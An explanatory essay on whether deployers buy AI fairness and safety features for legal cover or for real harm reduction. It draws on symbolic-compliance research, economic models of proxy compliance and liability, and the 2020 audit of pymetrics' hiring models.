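# When Buyers of AI Safety Features Want Legal Cover Rather Than Performance

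## What a buyer gets from a safety feature

Vendors, the companies that build and sell AI systems, usually also sell safety or fairness features, such as filters that block certain outputs or tests of whether a hiring tool favors one group over another. A deployer, the company that buys the system and uses it on applicants, borrowers or customers, might want such a feature because it wants to harm fewer people. It might also want something to show a judge when a person it has harmed sues. Both motives can lead to the same purchase, so they are hard to tell apart from outside, but they give the vendor reasons to do different work.

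Suppose an employer is choosing between two résumé screeners. One vendor's engineers have spent a year finding out why their tool ranked women lower and fixing the causes. They recheck its rankings at each customer every quarter, but they have no certificate for this work. The other vendor has done much less of it, but offers a bias audit (a test, usually by an outside firm, of how a tool's outcomes differ between groups), extensive documentation, and a promise to pay the employer's legal costs if a rejected applicant sues.

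The rechecked screener has better performance, which here means how much a feature reduces the harm it is named for. The audited screener gives more legal cover, which means anything that lowers a buyer's expected legal cost if harm occurs, whether or not it makes harm less likely.

A buyer might not care whether a safety feature prevents harm or only provides legal cover, because both can save the same amount of money. Suppose an employer's hiring tool has a 10% chance of discriminating. If it does, there is a 20% chance that someone sues, and if they sue, a 50% chance that the employer loses, which would cost $2 million. The expected cost is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × $2 million, or $20,000. Engineers who halve the chance of discrimination reduce that cost by $10,000. An audit report that halves the chance of losing in court reduces it by the same amount, but applicants remain just as likely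 to face discrimination.

### How liability reaches the deployer

Kelley and Rogers write in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* that US employers are liable for discrimination whether a human employee or an AI performed the discriminatory act. A claim can take two forms. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and usually requires intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no intent is proved. Disparate impact matters more for software, since a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

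To spot a lopsided result, US employers have long used the four-fifths rule. It starts from the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a screener advances 50 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women, the sum is

0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72

and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Four more women per hundred would bring the tool up to the line, with men still well ahead. The rule is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a low ratio can still defend itself by showing a business need for the practice, and an applicant can answer that a less discriminatory alternative existed, meaning a model that serves the same purpose about as well with smaller group disparities. The rule's own footing is also shaky at the moment. It comes from federal hiring guidelines of 1978, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact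 Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines to the White House for review.

Outside discrimination law, the usual legal claim against a deployer is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. Testing a system may prevent the injury, and the record of the test is evidence of care even if the injury still happens.

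Two other devices reduce a company's legal exposure more directly. A safe harbor is a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Whether it also protects people depends on how well those conditions prevent the harm. An indemnity is a vendor's contractual promise to pay a customer's legal costs for specified claims. It does not by itself make applicants or borrowers safer, but it shifts those costs to the vendor, who may then have a reason to prevent the harm.

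Without such a contract, the law might not apply to the vendor at all. US fair-lending law, for instance, covers institutions that extend credit but not vendors of credit scores. The law affects such a vendor mainly through what its customers ask for.

### Symbolic compliance

Employers faced a version of the résumé-screener choice long before AI. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but did not specify which offices or procedures employers needed to comply. Employers responded by creating antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures, equal-opportunity offices and formal evaluation systems, a response the sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying. Many of these measures did little to change who got hired or promoted. Edelman and others call this symbolic compliance, meaning visible structures that signal attention to the law whether or not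 they change how employers treat workers.

Edelman also argued that as the structures spread, lawyers and then judges came to treat having them as a sign of obeying the law. She named this process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over the period. They deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent.

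*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) is a follow-up that uses the same data to examine who won. According to the paper, the team put the opinions in the Westlaw legal database in date order, took every fiftieth, and had trained law students code how each judge treated 45 types of structure. Judges "deferred" when they used a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In one case from 2000, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, employees were supposed to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, but the plaintiff's supervisor was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this flaw in the employer's policy, but reasoned that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

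Deference of this sort appeared in 20 to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. For each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it, the odds that the employee won anything were about two-thirds lower (a coefficient of −1.10 in a logistic regression). For each structure that a judge examined and found adequate, they were about 70% lower. An unexamined structure was therefore worth nearly as much to an employer as one that a judge had examined and approved, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

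Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that deference may not cause employers to win, since a judge may decide for the employer first and cite the grievance procedure afterwards. But the association holds after they control for judges' politics, and when they compare opinions by the same judge. It is also about as large in a subset of rulings where judges may not lawfully draw inferences in the employer's favor. These checks make it less likely that judges are deliberately citing procedures to justify decisions they have already made. They are less able to rule out the strength of the claims as an explanation, since a weak case gives a judge little reason to inspect anyone's procedures and would probably lose regardless. The direction of cause hardly matters for a buyer's incentives, because an employer's lawyer who reads these opinions sees that structures and victories occur together and advises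 the employer to adopt the structures.

The sample ends in 1999, so applying the result to AI audits is an inference. It is a natural one, because an audit report is the kind of document a busy court can accept without reading. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) applies the same idea to watermarks, the embedded signals that identify AI-made content. It warns that without enforceable standards or independent oversight, companies can use watermarks to signal safety while delivering little of it.

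### Three accounts of what the demand does

On the most pessimistic account, legal cover replaces performance. If a cheap, visible signal earns the same legal defense as an expensive fix that works, buyers ask for the signal and vendors provide nothing more. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) calls this proxy compliance and says it occurs where signals cost less than real mitigation and enforcement depends on evidence that outsiders can verify. It can happen without bad faith, since a manager who has bought an audit may sincerely believe that the problem is solved. Krieger and colleagues cite experiments in which people from high-status groups judged a company fair to women and minorities because it had diversity programs, even when shown evidence that it was unfair.

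The opposing view is that the desire for legal cover gets performance work funded, and that nobody would fund the engineers if no lawyer were worried about a claim. The best evidence comes from lending, where the law has applied to automated decisions for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee who worked at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit, and nearly all of those institutions tested models for discrimination. A few firms went beyond symbolic compliance by building thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest among those within 1 to 2% of the best performance. One interviewee said that nobody does such work "out of the good and kindness of their heart."

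Edelman's own line of research allows for this. Krieger and colleagues note that structures did raise the number of women and minority managers when they had concrete goals and someone outside the organization held the employer to account for meeting them. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the subject, lists open questions, including the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective.

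Buyers may also care about neither legal cover nor how well a safety feature performs, and choose on price and capability. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports from industry interviews that bias testing was typically informal and began with one interested person, without a business mandate. Even in lending, people interviewed by Black and colleagues described modeling teams that would give up almost no accuracy to reduce a disparity. If a baseline model scored 0.50 on a standard measure of how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers, some modelers would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49.

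The three accounts lead to different predictions about what would happen if liability disappeared. If legal cover had been displacing performance, buyers would drop the audits and applicants would be no worse off, perhaps better. If buyers had been getting performance because they wanted cover, the disparities would grow. If buyers never cared about either, little would change.

In the interviews, lenders' staff mostly described legal motives. They told Black and colleagues that supervision drove them more than lawsuits did. Financial regulators can examine a bank without a complaint, while the EEOC mostly waits for one. A lawyer at one institution said its search for less discriminatory models was "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than to fend off litigation.

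Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) report something similar from Europe in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*. An Italian professor said that companies' interest in fairness techniques "was motivated by the rules, by the law", as it had been with privacy before. A Dutch professor said that an insurer he worked with did not necessarily think its models were unfair, but wanted to be ready for legislation and perhaps to influence it. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 2022 interviews with ten senior academics, who described their partners' motives second-hand. One of them saw a real shift in attitudes, with ethics now the first consideration. Evidence of a legal motive also can't decide between the displacement account and the payment account, because both begin from that motive.

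### Five signs that cover drives demand

Buyers' motives are hard to observe, but signs of them are easier to find. We would expect each of the following signs if buyers mainly wanted legal cover, but each also has at least one innocent explanation.

Features stop at the legal threshold. A vendor that tunes its screener only until the impact ratio reaches 0.80 is designing for the four-fifths rule. The hiring vendor pymetrics, which trained its models to pass that rule, is a natural case to examine. But engineers need a target, and a published number is convenient. Further gains may also reduce accuracy. Many products just above 0.80, with few at 0.90 or 0.95, would be stronger evidence than a single product at 0.81, especially if vendors could easily have gone further.

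Demand for safety features changes when liability changes, and recent events in the United States are close to an experiment on this. Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pulled back from disparate impact cases in August 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* described it as the latest federal agency to give up such cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, has removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive lawsuits by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the fiscal year that ended in September, part of a general decline.

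If fairness budgets shrink now, that won't be clean evidence that buyers wanted legal cover. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the underlying credit statute to prohibit disparate impact, so liability has fallen less than the headlines suggest. The politics that changed enforcement may also have changed what executives want. Conversely, a new law can raise demand simply because buyers learn from it about a harm they had overlooked.

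Safety features follow legal categories. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly test credit models for race and sex, although the law protects other groups too, because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing." This suggests that the tests follow what regulators enforce more closely than what the statute requires.

Still, researchers also focus on legally protected classes, though they do not face the same legal exposure. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) observes that technical measures of fairness treat these classes as if they were the only groups that matter. Such measures miss a worker marked down for an irrelevant trait such as height. A vendor may have taken its categories from this research rather than chosen them for legal cover. The choice also depends on the available data. Lenders can estimate race from surnames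 and addresses, using a method the consumer bureau has described in a white paper, but many other traits cannot be estimated this way. And the law protects these groups because people have discriminated against them.

Buyers avoid tests that could be used against them. A company that wants legal cover rather than fewer harms may prefer not to have a record of the harms. One lawyer in the lending interviews said that testing when the law doesn't require it could add legal risk. Many lenders also keep the results of bias tests from the people who build the models, who may be told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it.

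That second practice has a fairly good alternative explanation. Lenders fear that a modeler who can see race data, or who can run a bias estimator 150 times and work backwards, will end up using race in the model, which would be disparate treatment. This fear is also legal, but it concerns a different violation, and firms may hold it in good faith even where it hinders efforts to reduce disparities. Privacy and cost can also keep a company from testing.

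Finally, nobody checks the tool's results once it is in use. An audit before the sale measures how the tool performs on the auditor's data, but its effect on applicants depends on the employer's own pool, its cutoff score and how recruiters use the rankings. Fazelpour and Lipton make the same point about "certifiably fair" models, whose designers don't consider the setting in which the models will be used. A buyer that wants legal cover already has its certificate, so it has little reason to check again after six months, as a buyer that wants performance would.

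Checking is difficult because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done, and a small one may hire too few people for the ratios to mean much. But difficulty can't fully explain a failure to check when the company already tracks the model for other reasons. An interviewee told Black and colleagues that some lenders let a model's accuracy slip by 2.5 or 5% before they retrain it, so someone is measuring the slippage. If a company watches accuracy that closely after deployment and never looks at disparity, a desire for legal cover becomes a much more likely explanation.

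## Why a vendor may meet the visible requirement and stop

Legal cover and performance compete for a buyer's money, and each also affects how much the other is worth to the buyer. For example, a buyer that already has a good legal defense has less reason to pay for a fix that prevents harm.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A tool has a 2% chance of causing a serious harm during a contract. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the deployer is liable, which would cost it $10 million. The expected legal cost is

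0.02 × 0.50 × $10 million = $100,000

The vendor sells two features. A repair halves the chance of harm, which lowers the expected cost from $100,000 to $50,000. An audit file doesn't change the chance of harm, but it lowers the expected cost to $20,000 by cutting the chance of liability after a harm from 50% to 10%.

Suppose the deployer buys the audit file first. The repair would now cut the deployer's expected cost from $20,000 to $10,000, so it is worth only $10,000 to the deployer, though it would protect just as many people as before. If each feature costs $30,000, the deployer buys the file and stops. If the vendor had never offered the file, the deployer would have bought the repair, and the chance of harm would be 1% instead of 2%.

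This reverses if the law grants cover only to deployers whose results are good. Suppose the audit file protects the deployer in court only if the tool's chance of harm is 1% or less. The file is then useless without the repair. For a deployer that has the file, the repair cuts the expected cost from $100,000 to $10,000, so the repair is worth $90,000. The deployer's total costs, including the price of the features, are then as follows.

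| Purchase | If the file protects any buyer | If the file protects only buyers with good results |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Repair only | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Audit file only | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| Both | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The cheapest choice in the middle column is the file alone, and in the right-hand column it is both features.

Real tests of results are sometimes wrong, so most legal cover will fall somewhere between these columns. If a repaired tool always passes the test and an unrepaired one passes half the time, the repair is worth $50,000 to a deployer with the file, the same as if nobody sold files. In this example, cover encourages repairs only if unrepaired tools fail the test more than half the time. Other numbers would move the break-even point, but a weak enough test always makes the repair worth less than it would be without cover.

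### What a court can observe

The audit file has value only because the deployer's liability depends on something besides the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares this kind of rule with strict liability, under which whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were. They therefore choose the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is also the best level for society. An audit file that only showed how careful the deployer had been would be worth nothing under this rule.

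Under a negligence rule, a company that causes harm pays damages only if it took less care than the court requires. The company therefore takes exactly that much care, because any more would cost money without reducing its liability. If the court sets the standard at the socially best level, we want companies to meet it and stop.

A negligence rule gives people too little reason to take precautions that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't include this in the standard of care, but strict liability still gives the driver the right incentive. A court also can't observe engineers' quarterly rechecks of a hiring tool unless they leave a record it would understand. On similar grounds, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that no-fault liability generally complements efforts to control risk through insurers,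 since it leaves less room to avoid liability through legal argument.

Strict liability has its own weaknesses as a solution. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works poorly when victims don't know that someone has harmed them. Rejected job applicants often won't know, because they see neither the tool's ranking of them nor its ranking of anyone else. Regulation works poorly when the regulator knows too little about the risk. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

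### The vendor's choice

So far the vendor has simply offered both features. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, by Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson of the University of Bath, models what the vendor would choose to build. In their model, the regulator penalizes the vendor rather than the deployer, and needs evidence to do so.

The vendor moves first, choosing how auditable to make the system and how much mitigation to do. Auditability is how easily others can get evidence about the system, for example through documentation, access for testers, or the right to publish what they find. Mitigation is the work that makes harm less likely. The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to buy, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. Harm then either occurs or doesn't.

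The deployer buys if auditability reaches a procurement floor, which is the visible requirement a product must meet before a buyer will purchase it. The floor comes from outside the model, perhaps from a law or a certification scheme. If the deployer buys, the two payoffs are

Vendor's payoff = value of the sale − cost of auditability − cost of mitigation − penalty × chance of harm × (chance of evidence + independent audit)

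Deployer's payoff = value of the tool − cost of integration − cost of monitoring − exposure × chance of harm × (1 − recoverable share × chance of evidence)

"Independent audit" is the extra risk of a penalty from regulators or outside testers who don't need the vendor's permission. "Exposure" is what a harm costs the deployer. The deployer can recover a share of this cost if it has evidence. Burnat and Davidson divide that share by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost, so the share shrinks as it becomes harder to switch to another vendor.

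We solve the model starting from the last decision, how much the deployer monitors. The deployer monitors until additional monitoring would cost more than the extra recovery it could expect. A deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from evidence, so it monitors less.

The vendor anticipates this when it chooses auditability. Going above the floor wins no extra sales, costs money, and makes evidence of harm more likely. The deployer monitors slightly less when the vendor is more open, but Burnat and Davidson prove that this never fully offsets the extra evidence. The vendor therefore does best to stop exactly at the floor, as long as the sale is valuable enough to justify reaching it.

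Mitigation has no floor. The vendor keeps adding it until a little more would cost more than the penalties it avoids, which gives

mitigation = (penalty ÷ cost of mitigation) × (H + independent audit)

H = 1 − exp(−α × auditability − β × monitoring) ÷ (1 + β × monitoring)

Here α and β measure how well auditability and monitoring produce evidence. Without the division by 1 + β × monitoring, H would be the chance of evidence. The division makes H a little larger because mitigation also benefits the vendor in a second way: the deployer monitors a safer product less and so finds less evidence against the vendor. The formula has only one solution, because more mitigation means less monitoring, so the right side falls as the left side rises. If the formula gives more mitigation than it takes to eliminate the harm, the vendor stops when the chance of harm reaches zero.

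Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance when auditability is at the floor and mitigation is below the best level for society. The vendor in their model always stops at the floor, so even a tiny shortfall in mitigation counts as proxy compliance. Their chart uses a narrower label, "proxy-dominant", for cases where mitigation is less than half the best level.

The worked example starts with a 0.6 chance of harm and a floor of 0.2, and sets nearly every other parameter to 1. The best level of mitigation is then 0.6, which eliminates the harm. The switching cost is 9 under high lock-in and 1 when switching is easier.

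| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row the deployer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find.

Most of the mitigation in the first row comes from the visible requirement. With no monitoring, this floor alone would produce mitigation of 0.18. If we remove the floor and keep the high lock-in, the same equations give mitigation of only about 0.09 and expected harm of about 0.51. If we instead raise the floor from 0.2 to 0.5, expected harm falls to about 0.19, a bigger improvement than easier switching brings.

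The floor works in this model because meeting it produces evidence that a regulator can use against the vendor. Much real paperwork produces no such evidence. Under symbolic compliance, α would be close to zero, meaning that the vendor's documents reveal almost nothing, and expected harm would be about 0.51 however high the floor is.

### Four ways to get more mitigation

Burnat and Davidson consider four policies. The first is audit rights, which let outsiders test a system without the vendor's cooperation. They prove that strong enough audit rights eliminate proxy compliance at any level of lock-in, and they call audit rights the strongest single policy in the model.

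The worked example sets independent audit to 1, but a value of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm, even with high lock-in. Easier switching therefore contributes nothing to the zero in the table. Adding the audit value of 1 to the chance of evidence gives about 1.18, which can't be a literal probability, and Burnat and Davidson describe the sum as an index of exposure. None of this applies if auditors depend on the vendor for access or for their next contract, because such audits add little to the vendor's risk.

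Portability measures, such as compatible interfaces or a right to export data and fine-tuned models, make it easier for a deployer to switch vendors. In the example, portability cuts expected harm by about 27%, but it works only if the deployer cares about the harm and can detect it. It also leads to more monitoring, which costs money, so Burnat and Davidson don't conclude that portability always makes society better off.

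Mandatory incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that doesn't pass through the deployer's contract with the vendor. Its value depends on how many incidents reach the regulator in a form it can act on and what it then does about them, so a legal duty that companies mostly ignore adds almost nothing.

Outcome-linked liability makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, regardless of what its documents contain. The vendor still stops at the minimum that procurement requires, but it has a reason to mitigate harm that doesn't depend on evidence it controls. This policy is close to Shavell's strict liability and leaves an audit file with the least value.

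Audit rights may be stronger than portability, but the model gives no reason to prefer them to incident reporting or outcome-linked liability. In the formula for mitigation, all three add to the vendor's exposure. With high lock-in and no independent audit, adding 0.1 through any of them lowers expected harm by about 0.09 rather than the full 0.1, because the deployer responds by monitoring less. The choice among them depends on which one a government can deliver, which can't be determined from the model.

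European law has partial versions of most of these. Under the EU's AI Act, provider-controlled documents count toward auditability, and the AI Office can run its own evaluations, which is a form of independent audit. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Burnat and Davidson therefore treat outcome-linked liability as a benchmark rather than a description of current law.

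### Do buyers look only at the visible requirement?

In the model, vendors stop at the floor largely because deployers buy any product that reaches it. Deployers do this even though they see exactly how much mitigation the vendor has done and would benefit from more. If they refused products that were likely to harm their customers, vendors might have to do more mitigation to make a sale.

Some real buyers probably behave like the deployer in the model because they can't judge anything beyond the visible requirement. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes public agencies that buy AI because they lack the expertise to build it, using procurement rules designed for goods and basic services. But agencies also get AI features through cheap purchases, subscriptions or donations that don't trigger any review, the paper reports, so there is effectively no minimum requirement for those features.

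A visible requirement can also inform a buyer who can't check a vendor's good answers, because blank or evasive answers are informative too. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines the factsheets that vendors fill in so that local governments can vet their AI. Its interview script mentions that some vendors struggled to answer certain questions.

People also favor visible good deeds when no law is involved. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) points out that a hybrid car brings more prestige than insulating a house, though insulation does more for the environment. It also cites research on an Italian program that gave blood donors bronze, silver and gold medals. The medals had a significant effect only when newspapers published the results, and donors tended to bunch just above the cutoff for each medal. So vendors that bunch just above a legal threshold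 may want a good reputation as much as a legal defense.

An employer that avoids testing its hiring tool isn't necessarily following a lawyer's advice. The same essay describes an experiment in which participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose $5 each. In another version, they didn't know which option was better for the stranger, but could find out immediately for free. Half chose not to find out and took the $6, even though they were anonymous and nobody could sue them.

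*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption about buyers. In the paper, one provider sells a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the agency loses money through a damaged reputation or a penalty. Agencies can pay for their own safety training, and they will also pay the provider more for a safer model. The provider therefore profits from safety even though it doesn't bear the cost of accidents.

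Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its work makes every agency safer but it has to bargain with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. If the agencies could act together, they would sometimes pay it to do more.

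Tsoy's conclusions are more optimistic than Burnat and Davidson's mainly because the buyers in his model lose more when there are more accidents, a link that legal cover weakens. When the agencies in his model add their own safety training to the provider's, the effective total of training behind each chatbot is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)), where b measures how much accidents cost the agencies and β how quickly training reduces accidents. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for H.) If β is 1, an audit file that cut the agencies' accident costs by 80% would reduce this total to about 45% of its previous level, as long as the agencies still did some training of their own. The part of the accident risk that training can reduce would more than double.

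Legal cover wouldn't usually cut costs that much, since it doesn't restore a company's reputation with its customers. Tsoy also limits the model to fairly small errors and assumes perfect enforcement when considering regulation. Still, buyers who start out caring about real accidents can end up paying for less safety because someone sold them legal cover.

### Adding legal cover to the model

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor meets the floor to make a sale, but the deployer gets no legal cover from buying a product that meets it. The closest thing to cover in the model is lower exposure for the deployer, so we can ask what happens if the audit file lowers that exposure.

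The deployer then monitors less, and the vendor does less mitigation. In the equation for monitoring, halving exposure has the same effect as doubling 1 + s, so legal cover reduces monitoring in the same way as lock-in. If the file protected the deployer completely, monitoring would stop and expected harm would rise to about 0.42, from 0.27 with easier switching or 0.37 with high lock-in. The increase is smaller with high lock-in because the deployer was already barely monitoring.

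In this model, unconditional cover displaces performance, though not completely. Cover that requires the deployer to keep monitoring would have the opposite effect. The deployer would have a new reason to monitor, its monitoring would produce evidence, and the vendor would respond with more mitigation. As in the buyer's arithmetic, the condition attached to the cover matters most.

Burnat and Davidson also assume that auditability and mitigation have separate costs, so writing more documentation never takes engineers away from fixing the product. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when two tasks compete for the same person's time. Its main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests don't measure. Some might also game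 the tests. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students the answers to a state exam.

They prove that offering no reward for the measurable task can be best. In their example, a home contractor's punctuality is easy to measure but attention to detail isn't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's effort away from detail, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee. By this logic, a deployer that can't measure harm might do better to ignore audit scores than to choose vendors by them.

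But the two tasks can also help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if doing one task makes the other easier, there is more reason to reward the measurable one. Whether this holds for AI audits plausibly depends on the work they require. A vendor that collects data to document a disparity has already done some of the work of fixing it, but spending the same months formatting reports would not help. Another way to tell whether demand for legal cover displaces performance or supports it is therefore to check whether the work that earns the cover also helps reduce harm.

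The model has only one vendor, so it can't show whether competitors would try to outdo each other on mitigation or just offer the same certificate at a lower price. It also treats the vendor as the only company that can make the system safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) splits the work between a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it. It finds that a weak safety floor imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no floor at all. The developer of the general-purpose model can cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialist must still reach the floor, and the floor may be lower than the level the two would have reached without it. This happens in two of three domains in one of the paper's numerical examples, and imposing floors on both companies avoids it.

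In Burnat and Davidson's model, by contrast, a higher floor always increases mitigation until the harm is gone. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues do, and attributes it to their simpler model of costs, competition and bargaining. Economists therefore disagree about what a visible requirement does even in theory, and the answer seems to depend on who else could have done the safety work.

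Burnat and Davidson chose illustrative numbers rather than estimating them from data, so the fall in expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27 shows the direction of an effect but not its size in hiring or lending. They also make testable predictions. As deployers become more locked in, vendors' documentation should stay about the same while incidents increase. When outsiders gain access to a system, the gap between the vendor's reported results and independent ones should narrow. Researchers could compare similar sectors that adopt procurement requirements at different times, or follow deployers before and after they switch vendors. Comparisons between sectors could mislead, because the sectors that adopt requirements first may be the ones where AI was already doing the most harm.

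## Pymetrics: hiring models trained to pass the four-fifths rule

Outsiders rarely get enough access to a hiring tool to compare its results with the vendor's promises. The main exception is pymetrics, a New York company founded in 2013 that screens job applicants with computer games. One team of researchers examined its code in 2020, and another later obtained four years of its recommendations.

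An employer that hired pymetrics first picked high-performing employees in the role it wanted to fill, typically 50 to 100, and had them play twelve short games. pymetrics had adapted the games from psychological studies to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. It then trained a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, to tell these employees apart from a sample of other people who had played. Applicants played the same games, and pymetrics used the classifier to recommend those who played most like the high performers.

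*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes how pymetrics tested each classifier for bias before putting it into use. The company kept a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex, with equal proportions from each group that the EEOC recognizes. A data scientist ran the classifier on these players and calculated the impact ratio for the lowest-passing group. If the ratio was below 0.8, they retrained the model on other combinations of game features, looking for one that passed. If none did, pymetrics asked the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or did not deploy a model. The classifier never used race or sex as an input.

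In documentation quoted in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), pymetrics calls this "a threshold measurement", meaning that a model either passes or doesn't. If two passing models predicted equally well, the data scientist would choose the less biased one. On this description, the data scientist would choose a model with an impact ratio of 0.81 over one at 0.95 if the first predicted slightly better.

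The company also emphasized the legal standard in its marketing. In a paper for prospective customers, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it debiased every algorithm "to ensure we are compliant with EEOC regulations" and kept checking models once real applicants were using them. Co-founder Frida Polli was more modest in Fortune (2019), calling the four-fifths rule a "minimum standard for avoiding bias". She said that the company's software also used other measures and that most common hiring practices fail the rule. Her colleague Kelly Trindel wrote that practitioners typically default to legal standards of fairness, although academics and philosophers have others. Such marketing would appeal to buyers who want legal cover, and also to those who want a fairer tool and take passing the rule as a sign of fairness.

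### The 2020 audit

In summer 2020, pymetrics funded computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether its software did what the company claimed. Wilson and colleagues received the code, records of how data scientists had built seven models for real clients, and the full data behind one of them. They asked whether the code calculated the four-fifths test correctly and whether the training used race or sex. They also asked whether a dishonest client or a careless employee could get a biased model released, and whether the way pymetrics filled in missing data distorted the test.

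pymetrics passed. When the auditors supplied manipulated employee data, the software either found no acceptable model or found one that met the threshold. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model, but the auditors thought that a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist gave reasonable protection. Patterns of missing data did differ by race, especially between Black players and others, but filling the gaps by other methods hardly changed the impact ratio.

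The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the groups that pymetrics compared, or its practice of testing for bias after training. They also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, whether models customized for particular clients were fair, or how well the yearly checks on deployed models worked. They worried that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a given job, but had no way to test this directly.

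pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern earmarked for the audit team, according to *Algorithm Audits*, the lead auditor's web page. The company paid the full amount before seeing the findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from pymetrics and could publish unfavorable results after giving it 30 days to fix the problems. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, which states that they didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

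These precautions didn't satisfy everyone. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made the paper the focus of an essay on corporate capture of the conference that published it, and pointed to the conflicts of interest that medicine recognizes when companies fund evaluations of their own products. Wilson and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective, and that graduate students shouldn't have to work for nothing.

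Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the Pymetrics audit much more thorough than one that the rival vendor HireVue had commissioned. HireVue's auditor read the documentation for a single assessment and tested no data or models. HR Brew (2022) reported that both vendors called these reviews AI audits, as did a third vendor whose contractor vetted a chatbot's vocabulary. Because the label covered such different work, a buyer would learn little from it.

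But Brookings also noted that the Northeastern team disclosed no specific bias statistics for finished models, so readers of the audit can't tell whether pymetrics' models mostly had selection-rate ratios just above 0.80, as they would if the company did only what the rule required.

The agreed scope of the audit probably mattered more than the payment. No later evidence suggests that the auditors misreported anything they tested. But the contract required a report that pymetrics planned to distribute to its clients, and the auditors had agreed not to evaluate the legal threshold itself. An employer could use such a report as evidence of care without learning how its own applicants fared.

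### What happened to real applicants

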